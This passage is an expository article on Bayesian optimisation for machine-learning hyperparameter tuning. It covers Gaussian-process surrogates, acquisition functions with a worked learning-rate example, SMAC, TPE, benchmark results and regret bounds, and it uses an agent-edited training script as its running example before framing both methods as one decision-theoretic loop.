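# Bayesian optimisation as a special case of automated experimentation, and its limits when experiments are code changes

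## Training runs, hyperparameters and the experiment loop

Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing which experiment to run next when experiments are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, most often a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), and uses the model's predictions to pick the next candidate. In machine learning, the experiments are usually training runs, and the candidates are settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers. A newer approach uses a language model agent that reads the training program, rewrites part of it, runs the result and decides what to try next. Both approaches rely on training runs that end in a score.

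### What a training run produces

A language model is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or other short chunk of text. A training script feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its next-token predictions, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce that error. A training run starts with a fresh set of weights and repeats this cycle on new batches until it reaches some limit of time or data.

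The running example is one such script, train.py, from Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), an open-source project in which an agent edits the script overnight. The file contains a small GPT-style model and the code that trains it. Training always lasts five minutes on a single graphics processor, so about twelve runs fit into an hour. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses the script to compare search methods, with a model of roughly 50 million weights.

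To compare two runs, a researcher needs one number for each. This is usually the validation score, which measures the model's prediction error on text it was never trained on. Error on the training text is a poor choice because the model can partly memorise that text. For train.py, the validation score is validation bits per byte (val_bpb), and lower is better.

The unit comes from data compression. Suppose the model gave a probability of 1/8 to the token that actually came next. An ideal compressor working from the model's predictions would need $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits to store that token, and if the token is four bytes long, the cost is 0.75 bits per byte. Over a whole text the score is

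$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p_t}{B},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th token and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The unmodified train.py scored about 0.991 in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, which corresponds to squeezing the validation text to about an eighth of its size.

Dividing by bytes rather than tokens matters because models split text differently. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest in training compact language models, reports that a token typically covers about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a per-token average would unfairly penalise the larger vocabulary. Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer (the program that splits the text), as *Tokenizer Myths and Where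 To Find Them* (2026) points out, through both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits the model needs for each token. Karpathy's description of the measure as independent of vocabulary size is therefore a little too strong. This matters little for train.py, because the tokenizer is in a separate file that the agent may not edit, but it would matter in a search that could change the tokenizer.

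A change can lower val_bpb by making the model learn more from each batch. Under the five-minute limit, it can also lower val_bpb by making each step faster, so that the model trains on more text. You can't tell from the score alone which of these caused an improvement.

### A new number or a new program

The hyperparameters in train.py are named constants near the top of the file. They are settings chosen before training starts, unlike the weights, which training adjusts. Ferreira and colleagues collected them automatically by parsing the file and taking every top-level constant with a name in capitals and a plain value. This yielded 14 hyperparameters, though the researchers still had to set the range for each by hand.

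| Constant | What it controls | Default | Range searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPTH | number of layers | 8 | 4 to 24 |
| TOTAL_BATCH_SIZE | tokens processed per update of the weights | 524,288 | 65,536 to 2,097,152 |
| MATRIX_LR | learning rate for the weight matrices | 0.04 | 0.005 to 0.2 |
| WEIGHT_DECAY | how strongly weights shrink towards zero | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| WINDOW_PATTERN | which layers look at short or long stretches of text | SSSL | six patterns |

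The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too low, the model barely improves by the end of the five-minute run, and if it is too high, the updates overshoot and training can collapse. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 changes only one number in the file, and a list of 14 values still describes the run completely.

The optimiser is the rule that turns the error signal into changes to the weights. For weight matrices, train.py uses Muon, which averages the error signal over recent steps and orthogonalises the resulting matrix before applying it. AdamW, the older standard, computes a separate step size for each weight. Switching from Muon to AdamW replaces one procedure with another, and none of the 14 values records the change.

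Hyperparameter values tuned before a code change, such as a switch of optimiser, may no longer be good after it. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that, on the same language-model benchmark, Muon ran with a learning rate of 0.0036, while AdamW needed 0.000576 for the main body of the network, about a sixth as much, which the researchers had to find with a separate sweep. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser. The hyperparameters affected by a code change therefore need retuning, and anyone who skips this may reject a good change or credit a mediocre one.

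Under-tuning the baseline seems to have been common. Wen and colleagues took a recipe that many papers on new optimisers had used as their AdamW baseline, retuned only its learning rate, and got a speedup of up to 2×. Several of those papers had claimed a speedup of about 2× for their new optimisers. Against a properly tuned AdamW, no alternative in the study exceeded 1.4×.

In practice people mix hyperparameter changes with code changes. Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026), in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, ran a contest in which participants edit a single script that trains a model to make predictions from tables, and try to reach a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Switching from AdamW to Muon for the weight matrices cut the time from 74.32 minutes to 54.41. The next record, at 10.10 minutes, combined a higher learning rate and a wider network with a rewritten attention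 routine and lower-precision arithmetic. When the researchers tested the parts separately, most of the gain came from one hyperparameter change, the higher learning rate, and one code change, the attention rewrite. Even the ratio of Muon's learning rate to AdamW's does not carry over from one script to another. Muon's rate started at a tenth of AdamW's in this contest but was six times higher than AdamW's in the language-model benchmark.

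The boundary between a hyperparameter and a code change can move. A programmer could write both optimisers into train.py and add a constant, OPTIMIZER, with two permitted values. Swapping the optimiser would then be a hyperparameter change, like choosing a window pattern. A variation is a hyperparameter change if someone foresaw it and wrote the code for every permitted value in advance, and a code change if nobody has done that yet.

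### Five steps, and who used to take them

Whatever the candidate is, automated experimentation repeats the same five steps:

1. Propose a candidate, for instance train.py with a learning rate of 0.08.
2. Run it, which here means five minutes of training.
3. Measure the result, by computing val_bpb on the held-out text.
4. Update the basis for the next proposal. At a minimum this means adding the result to the history, the record of everything tried so far, and checking whether it beats the incumbent, the best candidate to date.
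5. Decide whether to stop, because the budget has run out or because improvements have become too rare to pay for. Otherwise return to the first step.

Computers always ran the trials and mostly measured the results, but the researcher chose each new setting from experience, kept the history in a notebook or in memory, and stopped when the results looked good enough or the deadline came. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) explains that researchers kept tuning by hand because people can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible, and many trials became practical only with computer clusters and graphics processors. According to Bergstra and Bengio's *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012), tuning by hand also needs no special software and teaches the researcher something about how the score responds to each setting. Its main drawback, in their view,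 is that the results are hard to reproduce.

### Grid search and random search

The simplest way to automate the proposals is to fix them all beforehand. In grid search the researcher picks a few values for each hyperparameter, and a program runs every combination. With one or two hyperparameters this works well. The trouble is that the numbers of values multiply. Two values for each of the 14 hyperparameters in train.py make $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ runs, or 57 days on one processor at five minutes each. Three values make 4.8 million runs and take 45 years. Five values make

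$$5^{14} = 6{,}103{,}515{,}625$$

runs, about 58,000 years of computing. A full day on one processor pays for 288.

Instead of following a grid, random search draws a value for each hyperparameter independently from its permitted range on every run. Learning rates are usually drawn on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.01 and 0.02 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.2. For most problems, random search works considerably better than a grid.

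Bergstra and Bengio explain the reason with an example of nine runs and two hyperparameters, only one of which affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of the hyperparameter that matters, because the other six runs repeat those values and change only the irrelevant one. Nine random draws test nine values of it. In general, a grid of $n$ runs over $k$ hyperparameters tests only $n^{1/k}$ values of each, while random search tests $n$ values of each, however many irrelevant hyperparameters are included.

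The chance of success is easy to compute. If a fraction $v$ of the search space (the set of all candidates a method can propose) gives good scores, then $T$ random runs hit that region at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - v)^T.$$

For a region covering 1% of the space, 300 runs succeed about 95% of the time. The total number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, but the number of important ones affects $v$. Suppose a good score requires each important hyperparameter to fall within the correct fifth of its range. One random run in 25 then succeeds with two important hyperparameters, and one in 625 with four. If all 14 were important, it would be one in 6.1 billion, which is the size of the five-value grid. Random search therefore has an advantage over the grid only to the extent that most hyperparameters do not matter much.

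Often only a few of a model's hyperparameters have much effect on its score. Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks to classify images from eight data sets, with seven hyperparameters to set. Eight random runs matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 runs. They then fitted a statistical model to the results and found that between one and four hyperparameters mattered, depending on the data set. The learning rate was always among them, but the others varied, so nobody could have designed a small grid in advance that covered the right ones for every data set.

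On a harder problem, tuning networks with 32 hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with an earlier search in which experts had combined grid search with their own judgement. Random search did equally well on four of the seven data sets and better on one, but the experts did better on the other two.

Unlike the experts, random search does not learn from earlier results. In its fourth step, the program only remembers the best candidate so far, and it draws its three-hundredth candidate exactly as it drew its first. This hurt its results on train.py, where Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of training time. From a starting score of 0.991, the best random candidate reached an average of 0.9873 over three repetitions, and 56% of the random runs crashed because the model did not fit in memory. A tree-structured Parzen estimator, which uses earlier results to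 concentrate on promising regions, crashed in 11% of its runs and reached 0.9768, nearly four times the improvement.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, but like grid search and random search, it needs a predefined list of hyperparameters and their ranges. If the candidates are all possible versions of train.py, there are no ranges to divide into a grid, and randomly chosen characters will almost never form a program that runs. A language model can propose sensible edits without such a list, so the loop can continue. This leaves the question of what else changes in the loop when each run varies a program instead of a list of numbers.

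## How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next run

After every run, Bayesian optimisation refits a statistical model, called a surrogate model, which predicts the score of any untried candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Fitting this model takes far less computing than training a network, so the extra computation is worthwhile when runs are slow. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes typical problems as having 20 or fewer settings and allowing up to a few hundred evaluations, each lasting minutes or hours.

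The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Run an initial design, a handful of candidates spread over the search space. Some programs draw them at random, and others take them from a Sobol sequence, a fixed series of points that fills a space evenly.
2. Fit the surrogate model to the history.
3. Find the candidate that maximises the acquisition function, a rule that turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a value for running that candidate next.
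4. Run the candidate, add its score to the history and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out. The output is the best candidate found, or, if the scores are noisy, the one with the best predicted score.

Steps 2 and 3 are what distinguish the method from random search.

### Predicting the score of an untried setting

The objective is the function $f$ that takes a candidate $x$ to its score, and nobody knows it beforehand. A Gaussian process expresses this ignorance as a distribution over functions in which the scores of any finite set of candidates are jointly normal. To specify one, a user needs an expected score for each candidate, usually the same constant everywhere, and a covariance for each pair of candidates. The kernel is the function that supplies the covariances. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which with unit variance is

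$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The scores of two candidates one length-scale $\ell$ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. The kernel thus encodes the assumption that similar settings give similar scores, and $\ell$ sets the distance over which scores stay correlated.

Suppose $n$ runs have given the scores $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. Let $\mathbf{K}$ be the table of kernel values between every pair of past candidates, $\mathbf{k}$ the list of kernel values between a new candidate $x$ and each past one, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. With a prior mean of zero, the model's prediction for $f(x)$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

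$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K} + \tau^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K} + \tau^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The variance starts at its prior value, $k(x,x)$, and the second term subtracts the uncertainty that the past runs remove. The scores $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the variance, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on the inputs of the past runs. Without noise, the mean equals the observed score at every past run, and the variance there is zero. Far from the data, both return to their prior values.

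With several hyperparameters, the kernel usually has a separate length-scale for each. A very long length-scale means the score hardly changes with that hyperparameter. The fitted model can therefore show which few hyperparameters matter, which random search does not do.

Someone has to choose the kernel and its parameters. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) argued that the squared-exponential kernel implies unrealistically smooth functions, and recommended the Matérn 5/2 kernel, under which functions can be differentiated only twice. A model of $D$ hyperparameters then has $D + 3$ parameters: one length-scale per hyperparameter, an overall variance, the noise and the constant mean. The usual practice was to take the single set of values that best fit the earlier runs. After only a few runs, many sets fit about equally well,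 so Snoek and colleagues averaged the acquisition function over many plausible sets, which worked better in their tests than using the single best fit.

### Turning predictions into a choice

An acquisition function chooses the next run by combining each candidate's predicted score with the uncertainty of that prediction. Always running the candidate with the highest predicted score is too greedy and tends to get stuck at a local peak, according to Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). If uncertainty alone decides, runs are used to map regions where good scores are unlikely.

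The most widely used one is expected improvement. Let $f^*$ be the incumbent's score, with higher scores better. A run at $x$ improves on the incumbent by $f(x) - f^*$ if that is positive and by nothing otherwise. The average of this quantity over the predicted normal distribution is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu_n(x) - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma_n(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_n(x) - f^*}{\sigma_n(x)},$$

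where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Expected improvement rises with both the predicted score and the uncertainty. A candidate with a mediocre prediction can still have a high value if the model is unsure about it, because a bad outcome costs no more than the run while a good one becomes the new incumbent.

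The upper confidence bound is simpler:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu_n(x) + \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(x).$$

The upper confidence bound rule ranks candidates by an optimistic estimate of their scores. The user has to choose $\beta_n$, which sets the degree of optimism, whereas expected improvement has no such setting. An older rule, probability of improvement, ranks candidates by $\Phi(z)$, the chance of beating the incumbent by any amount.

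All of these take little compute, so an ordinary numerical optimiser can search for the maximum by trying thousands of candidates without training anything. Most of the computation goes into solving a system of equations whose size is the number of past runs, and the time this takes grows as the cube of that number. For a day's 288 runs of train.py, that time is negligible.

Expected improvement is the best rule when one run remains and the final answer must be a candidate already tried. Frazier points out that it is not obviously optimal when more runs remain, because it ignores the value of information that would help later choices. Computing the optimal plan for many runs is extremely hard, and the drawbacks of approximating it have often outweighed the benefits.

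### A learning rate, worked through

Suppose the only hyperparameter is a learning rate, and let $x$ be its base-10 logarithm. The prior has mean zero and variance one, the kernel is squared-exponential with $\ell = 1$, and there is no noise. Scores are standardised, and higher is better. In the two completed runs, a learning rate of 0.0001 ($x = -4$) scored 0 and a learning rate of 0.01 ($x = -2$) scored 1. The next run can use either 0.001, which is between these two rates, or 0.1, which is beyond the better one.

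The two past candidates are two length-scales apart, so

$$\mathbf{K} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.138 \\ 1.019 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $x = -3$ is one length-scale from each run, so $\mathbf{k} = (0.607, 0.607)$. The predicted mean is $0.607 \times (-0.138 + 1.019) = 0.53$, and the variance formula gives 0.352, a standard deviation of 0.59. The point $x = -1$ is three length-scales from the first run and one from the second, so $\mathbf{k} = (0.011, 0.607)$. Its mean is $0.011 \times (-0.138) + 0.607 \times 1.019 = 0.62$, and its variance is 0.627, a standard deviation of 0.79.

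The incumbent's score is 1. For $x = -3$ this gives $z = -0.785$ and

$$\mathrm{EI}(-3) = -0.466 \times 0.216 + 0.593 \times 0.293 = 0.073.$$

For $x = -1$ it gives $z = -0.485$ and

$$\mathrm{EI}(-1) = -0.384 \times 0.314 + 0.792 \times 0.355 = 0.160.$$

The next run therefore uses the higher learning rate. Its predicted score is slightly better because the poor run at $x = -4$ is too far away to lower it, and its uncertainty is larger because it has only one close neighbour. A third candidate, right beside the incumbent, shows how the acquisition functions differ.

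| $x$ | Learning rate | Predicted score | Chance of beating the incumbent | Expected improvement | UCB with $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | 0.53 ± 0.59 | 22% | 0.07 | 1.72 |
| −1.9 | 0.0126 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 49% | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.62 ± 0.79 | 31% | 0.16 | 2.20 |

Among the candidates, probability of improvement is highest at $x = -1.9$, a tiny step from the incumbent with an almost even chance of a tiny gain. Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound are both highest at $x = -1$. If any learning rate is allowed, expected improvement peaks at about $x = -1.1$, a rate of about 0.08.

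Suppose the run at $x = -1$ scores a poor −0.5. After refitting, the prediction at $x = -3$ rises from 0.53 to 0.88, because a smooth curve that drops from 1 to −0.5 between $x = -2$ and $x = -1$ was probably already falling at $x = -2$, so its peak should lie further left. Expected improvement is now highest near $x = -2.55$, so the next run uses a learning rate of about 0.003.

The predictions and expected improvements depend on the length-scale $\ell$. With the same two results but $\ell$ = 0.5 instead of 1, the first two predictions become 0.14 ± 0.98 and 0.14 ± 0.99. Expected improvement is then about 0.10 at both points, so there is almost no reason to prefer either learning rate.

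### SMAC, TPE and CMA-ES

A Gaussian process is a natural choice when every hyperparameter is a number. It is less convenient for a choice among named options, such as the six window patterns in train.py, or for a hyperparameter that applies only under certain conditions. For instance, if train.py had a constant for choosing between Muon and AdamW, a setting specific to Muon would be meaningless in the AdamW runs. SMAC and TPE, the two Bayesian optimisers that Ferreira and colleagues ran on train.py, both use other models in place of the Gaussian process.

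SMAC uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree divides the search space by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether DEPTH exceeds 10, and predicts a constant score inside each resulting region. The trees differ because each one learns from a different random resample of the history. As *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) sets out, with $B$ trees whose predictions are $r_1(x), \dots, r_B(x)$, the surrogate's mean and variance are

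$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r_b(x), \qquad \hat\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(r_b(x) - \hat\mu(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Uncertainty is measured by how much the trees' predictions disagree. *Hyperboost* (2021) notes that the first version of SMAC used this rule and that later versions use a revised forest model. SMAC then applies an acquisition function as before. *SMAC3* (Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up for hyperparameters as a Sobol initial design, a random forest and a form of expected improvement suited to scores with occasional extreme values. The package handles several levels of conditions, so the choice of a model can activate the choice of an optimiser, which then activates that optimiser's own settings.

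The forest's uncertainty is cruder than a Gaussian process's. Splits can only fall between observed values, so a forest fitted to the first two learning-rate runs would give $x = -1$ the same mean and variance as $x = -2$, where the score is already known. *Hyperboost* accordingly describes Gaussian processes as better for small numerical search spaces and forests as better for large ones with named options and conditions.

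TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, reverses the modelling problem. Instead of predicting the score of a given candidate, it models where good and bad candidates lie. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduced it in 2011, and Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes its components in detail. After an initial random phase, each round goes like this:

1. Sort the history by score and split it into a better group, containing a fraction $\gamma$ of the runs, and a worse group containing the rest. One of the original rules sets $\gamma$ to 0.15, so after 100 runs the better group has 15 members.
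2. Estimate a probability density for each group by placing a small bump at every member and adding the bumps up. Call the densities $l(x)$ for the better group and $g(x)$ for the worse.
3. Draw a number of candidates from $l$ and run the one with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$.

Bayes' rule shows why the ratio makes sense. The probability that a run at $x$ lands in the better group is

$$P(\text{better} \mid x) = \frac{\gamma\, l(x)}{\gamma\, l(x) + (1-\gamma)\, g(x)},$$

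which rises whenever $l(x)/g(x)$ rises. With $\gamma = 0.15$ and a ratio of 5, it is 47%. TPE therefore maximises a probability of improvement, with the boundary between the groups in place of the incumbent's score. Its inventors derived the rule from expected improvement, but Watanabe explains that under TPE's assumptions the two criteria rank candidates identically. TPE consequently leans towards searching near its good runs. How strongly depends on the split: on one standard test function, a fixed $\gamma$ needed about 500 evaluations to find the best region, while a rule that shrinks $\gamma$ as the history grows needed about 100.

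In its basic form, TPE uses only the ranking of the scores, which helps when runs crash. Ferreira and colleagues recorded every run that ran out of memory as a val_bpb of 100, about a hundred times the normal value. TPE puts such a run in the worse group, however large the penalty. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel would have to distort its whole predicted curve to fit the jump.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws a batch of candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, moves the distribution's centre towards the best of them, and adapts its width and shape (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*). It is not Bayesian optimisation, because the distribution describes where to sample next and does not predict any candidate's score.

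### Origins, and a test against random search

The method is much older than its use in machine learning. Frazier traces it to Harold Kushner's work in 1964, which used the probability of improvement, and to papers from the 1970s by Jonas Mockus and Antanas Zilinskas. Mockus proposed expected improvement in 1975. Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch popularised Bayesian optimisation in 1998 with the Efficient Global Optimization algorithm, which combined expected improvement with a Gaussian process. Much of the early use was in engineering design.

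Snoek and colleagues brought Bayesian optimisation to the attention of people training neural networks. In their best-known experiment, they used it to tune nine hyperparameters of a three-layer image classifier that an expert had already tuned carefully. The expert's settings gave an error of 18% on the CIFAR-10 test images, equal to the best published result without extra training data. Bayesian optimisation found settings that gave 14.98%, with a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. They also repeated an earlier researcher's grid search of 288 combinations for a model that sorts documents by topic, where each run took five to ten hours. Bayesian optimisation found better settings with a fraction of the runs.

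Even so, researchers were slow to adopt Bayesian optimisation. A survey of papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 found that most tuned their hyperparameters, but only 6% to 7% used anything other than manual tuning, grid search or random search. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), who cite the survey in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, organised a public challenge in 2020 to settle whether Bayesian optimisation works better than random search.

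Entrants submitted optimisers, which the organisers ran without human help on 60 hidden problems. Each problem paired a standard machine-learning model with a data set and an error measure. The optimiser received the hyperparameters' ranges but not their real names, and proposed eight settings at a time for 16 rounds, or 128 evaluations in total. The organisers repeated every problem at least 30 times. A score of 0 equals the average result of a single random draw, and a score of 100 means the optimiser found the best known setting every time.

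Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a surrogate model. The organisers also calculated how many random draws it would take to match each score. The table lists the winner alongside some of the standard packages at their default settings.

| Optimiser | Method | Score | Random draws for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (winner) | Bayesian optimisation with several acquisition functions | 93.5 | 15,512 |
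| TuRBO | Bayesian optimisation with a local surrogate | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| Scikit-Optimize | Gaussian process, several acquisition functions | 88.1 | 2,114 |
| GPyOpt | Gaussian process, expected improvement | 85.4 | 978 |
| Hyperopt | TPE | 82.4 | 477 |
| pycma | CMA-ES | 78.7 | 220 |
| Random search | independent draws | 75.8 | 128 |

The winner was thus 121 times as efficient as random search, but it was built for the contest, and the ordinary packages are a better guide to what a user can expect. The Gaussian-process packages were about 8 to 17 times as efficient as random search, and TPE just under 4 times. The problems involved fairly small models that train quickly on ordinary processors, so the exact ratios may not carry over to language models. It is still hard to doubt that Bayesian optimisation beats random search. The organisers set out to show this, but the final problems were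 hidden and each entry ran on them only once, which left little room for tuning an optimiser to the test.

The challenge's runner-up, a team from NVIDIA, took half of its proposals from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, both unmodified, and scored 92.9, well above either package alone. Each package made little progress on some problems where the other did better. When the organisers reran all the entries with the hyperparameters' real names visible, several teams' optimisers improved greatly because they could start from settings that had worked on similar problems. A standard surrogate starts each search with only the hyperparameters' ranges and the kernel.

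### The regret guarantee

A contest shows how a method did on particular problems, but a 2010 conference paper by Srinivas and colleagues proved a general result for the upper confidence bound with a Gaussian process. The paper was the first to show how fast this kind of search approaches the best score.

They measure performance by regret. If $x^*$ is the best candidate in the search space, the regret of run $t$ is $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, the score lost by not having run $x^*$. The cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum over the first $T$ runs. Since the best run so far is at least as good as the average one, its distance from the optimum is at most $R_T/T$. If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, this distance shrinks to zero. The simplest version of the theorem covers a finite list of candidates. With a suitable schedule for $\beta_t$, it gives

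$$R_T \le \sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T} \quad \text{for all } T, \text{ with probability at least } 1 - \delta,$$

where $C$ depends only on the noise, $\delta$ is a failure probability that the user picks, and $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ noisy measurements could reveal about $f$, measured as information.

The proof starts by choosing $\beta_t$ large enough that, with probability $1 - \delta$, the true function stays within $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations of the prediction everywhere and at every round. The highest upper bound is then at least $f(x^*)$, so the regret of running the candidate with that bound is at most $2\sqrt{\beta_t}$ times its standard deviation. A run can therefore have large regret only where the prediction was very uncertain, and such a run removes a lot of uncertainty. $\gamma_T$ limits the total uncertainty that runs can remove, so large regrets cannot continue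 forever.

How fast $\gamma_T$ grows depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel with $d$ hyperparameters, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T(\log T)^{d+1}}$, up to further logarithmic factors. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tightens this to about $\sqrt{T}$ for the same algorithm, and proves the same rate for Matérn kernels that satisfy $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$, where $\nu$ is the kernel's smoothness parameter. The popular Matérn 5/2 kernel, with $\nu = 2.5$, meets this condition only when there is a single hyperparameter. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes the condition to $\nu > 2$, which Matérn 5/2 meets for any number of hyperparameters. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) shows that, without measurement noise,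 the total regret for the squared-exponential kernel stays below a constant however long the search runs.

The $\sqrt{T}$ rates hold with high probability for functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) quotes a lower bound showing that no algorithm can do better than order $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ on the hardest functions that a Matérn kernel permits. This exponent approaches 1 as the number of hyperparameters $d$ grows.

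These are statements about long-run rates, and they guarantee little for any particular budget. In one of their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues used 1,000 candidates, a noise variance of 0.025 and a $\delta$ of 0.1. With those values and the smallest possible $\gamma_T$, the original bound for 288 runs still allows an average regret of 1.2 prior standard deviations. The prescribed $\beta_t$ is also very conservative. In that experiment it adds 4.4 standard deviations to the prediction in the first round and 6.9 in the thousandth. Srinivas and colleagues got better results by dividing $\beta_t$ by five, which the theorem does not cover.

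The guarantee needs these conditions:

- **A known kernel.** The objective must be a random draw from a Gaussian process with the same kernel that the algorithm uses. A second version of the theorem allows any fixed function whose complexity, as measured by that kernel, is below a bound. If the candidates form a continuous range, the first version also needs a kernel smooth enough to rule out very jagged functions.
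- **A fixed, bounded domain.** The search space must be a finite list of candidates or a bounded, convex region with a fixed number of dimensions, and it must stay the same throughout the search.
- **Well-behaved noise.** Measurement errors must be independent and normally distributed with a known, constant variance. The second version accepts other kinds of noise, as long as the errors average zero given everything observed so far and never exceed a fixed size.

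Even ordinary hyperparameter tuning fails to meet the first condition, because programs estimate the kernel's length-scales from the same history they use to choose the next run. The theorem also applies only to the upper confidence bound. SMAC and TPE have no Gaussian-process kernel, so they cannot meet the first condition, and the evidence for using them comes from experiments.

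## Bayesian optimisation and code-editing agents as two versions of one loop

Bayesian optimisation and code-editing agents both use the results so far to choose the next experiment, a problem that decision theory describes in general terms. Describing both methods in those terms shows where they differ and which simplifications reduce the general problem to Bayesian optimisation.

### The general problem

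The description has six parts:

- The unknown world $w$ is whatever determines the results of experiments. For train.py, it includes the val_bpb that every possible version of the script would reach.
- The history $D$ records every action so far and its result.
- The action set $A(D)$ contains everything the experimenter could do next. It can depend on the history, because code written for one experiment is available to later ones.
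- The outcome model $p(y \mid a, D)$ gives the probability of each result $y$ of an action $a$. It averages over all the worlds that fit the history, weighted by how probable they are.
- The utility $u(D)$ is the value of finishing with the history $D$.
- The budget $b$ is the time or money left, and an action $a$ uses up $c(a)$ of it.

A policy is a rule that takes the history and the remaining budget and returns the next action, or stops. The ideal policy maximises the expected utility of the final history. Let $V(D, b)$ be the expected utility of continuing from $D$ with budget $b$ if every later choice is ideal. Then

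$$V(D, b) = \max\Bigl\{\,u(D),\ \max_{a \in A(D),\; c(a) \le b} \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[V(D \cup \{(a, y)\},\, b - c(a))\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The experimenter either stops, which is worth $u(D)$, or takes the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose an agent has time for two more actions, and one of four functions in the script is slowing training down. Rewriting that function would lower val_bpb by 0.004, and rewriting any of the others would do nothing. Each rewrite takes one action, and so does profiling, which measures where the time goes and identifies the slow function with certainty. If the agent rewrites two functions chosen at random, it has a one-in-two chance of including the slow one, so the expected gain is 0.002. If it profiles first and then rewrites the slow function, it gains 0.004. The ideal policy therefore starts with an action that cannot improve the score by itself.

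Computing the ideal policy is infeasible for realistic problems. With 1,000 possible actions and 10 possible results for each, every step multiplies the number of possible futures by 10,000, so ten steps produce $10^{40}$. Any practical method has to approximate the ideal policy or simplify the problem.

### From the general problem to expected improvement

The standard form of Bayesian optimisation makes five simplifications:

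1. The actions are the points of a fixed set $X$, such as all combinations of 14 hyperparameters within their ranges.
2. Every run costs the same and returns one number, $y = f(x)$. Leave out measurement noise for now.
3. The only unknown is the function $f$, and the model of it is a Gaussian process.
4. The utility is the best score in the history, $u(D) = \max y$.
5. The policy looks one step ahead, as if the next run were the last.

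Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, point out that expected improvement follows directly. If the incumbent's score is $f^*$, a run at $x$ changes the utility by

$$u(D \cup \{(x, y)\}) - u(D) = \max(y, f^*) - f^* = \max(y - f^*,\, 0).$$

Under the Gaussian process, $y$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$. Write $y = \mu_n(x) + \sigma_n(x)\,s$, where $s$ is a standard normal variable. The run beats the incumbent when $s > -z$, with $z = (\mu_n(x) - f^*)/\sigma_n(x)$, so the average gain is

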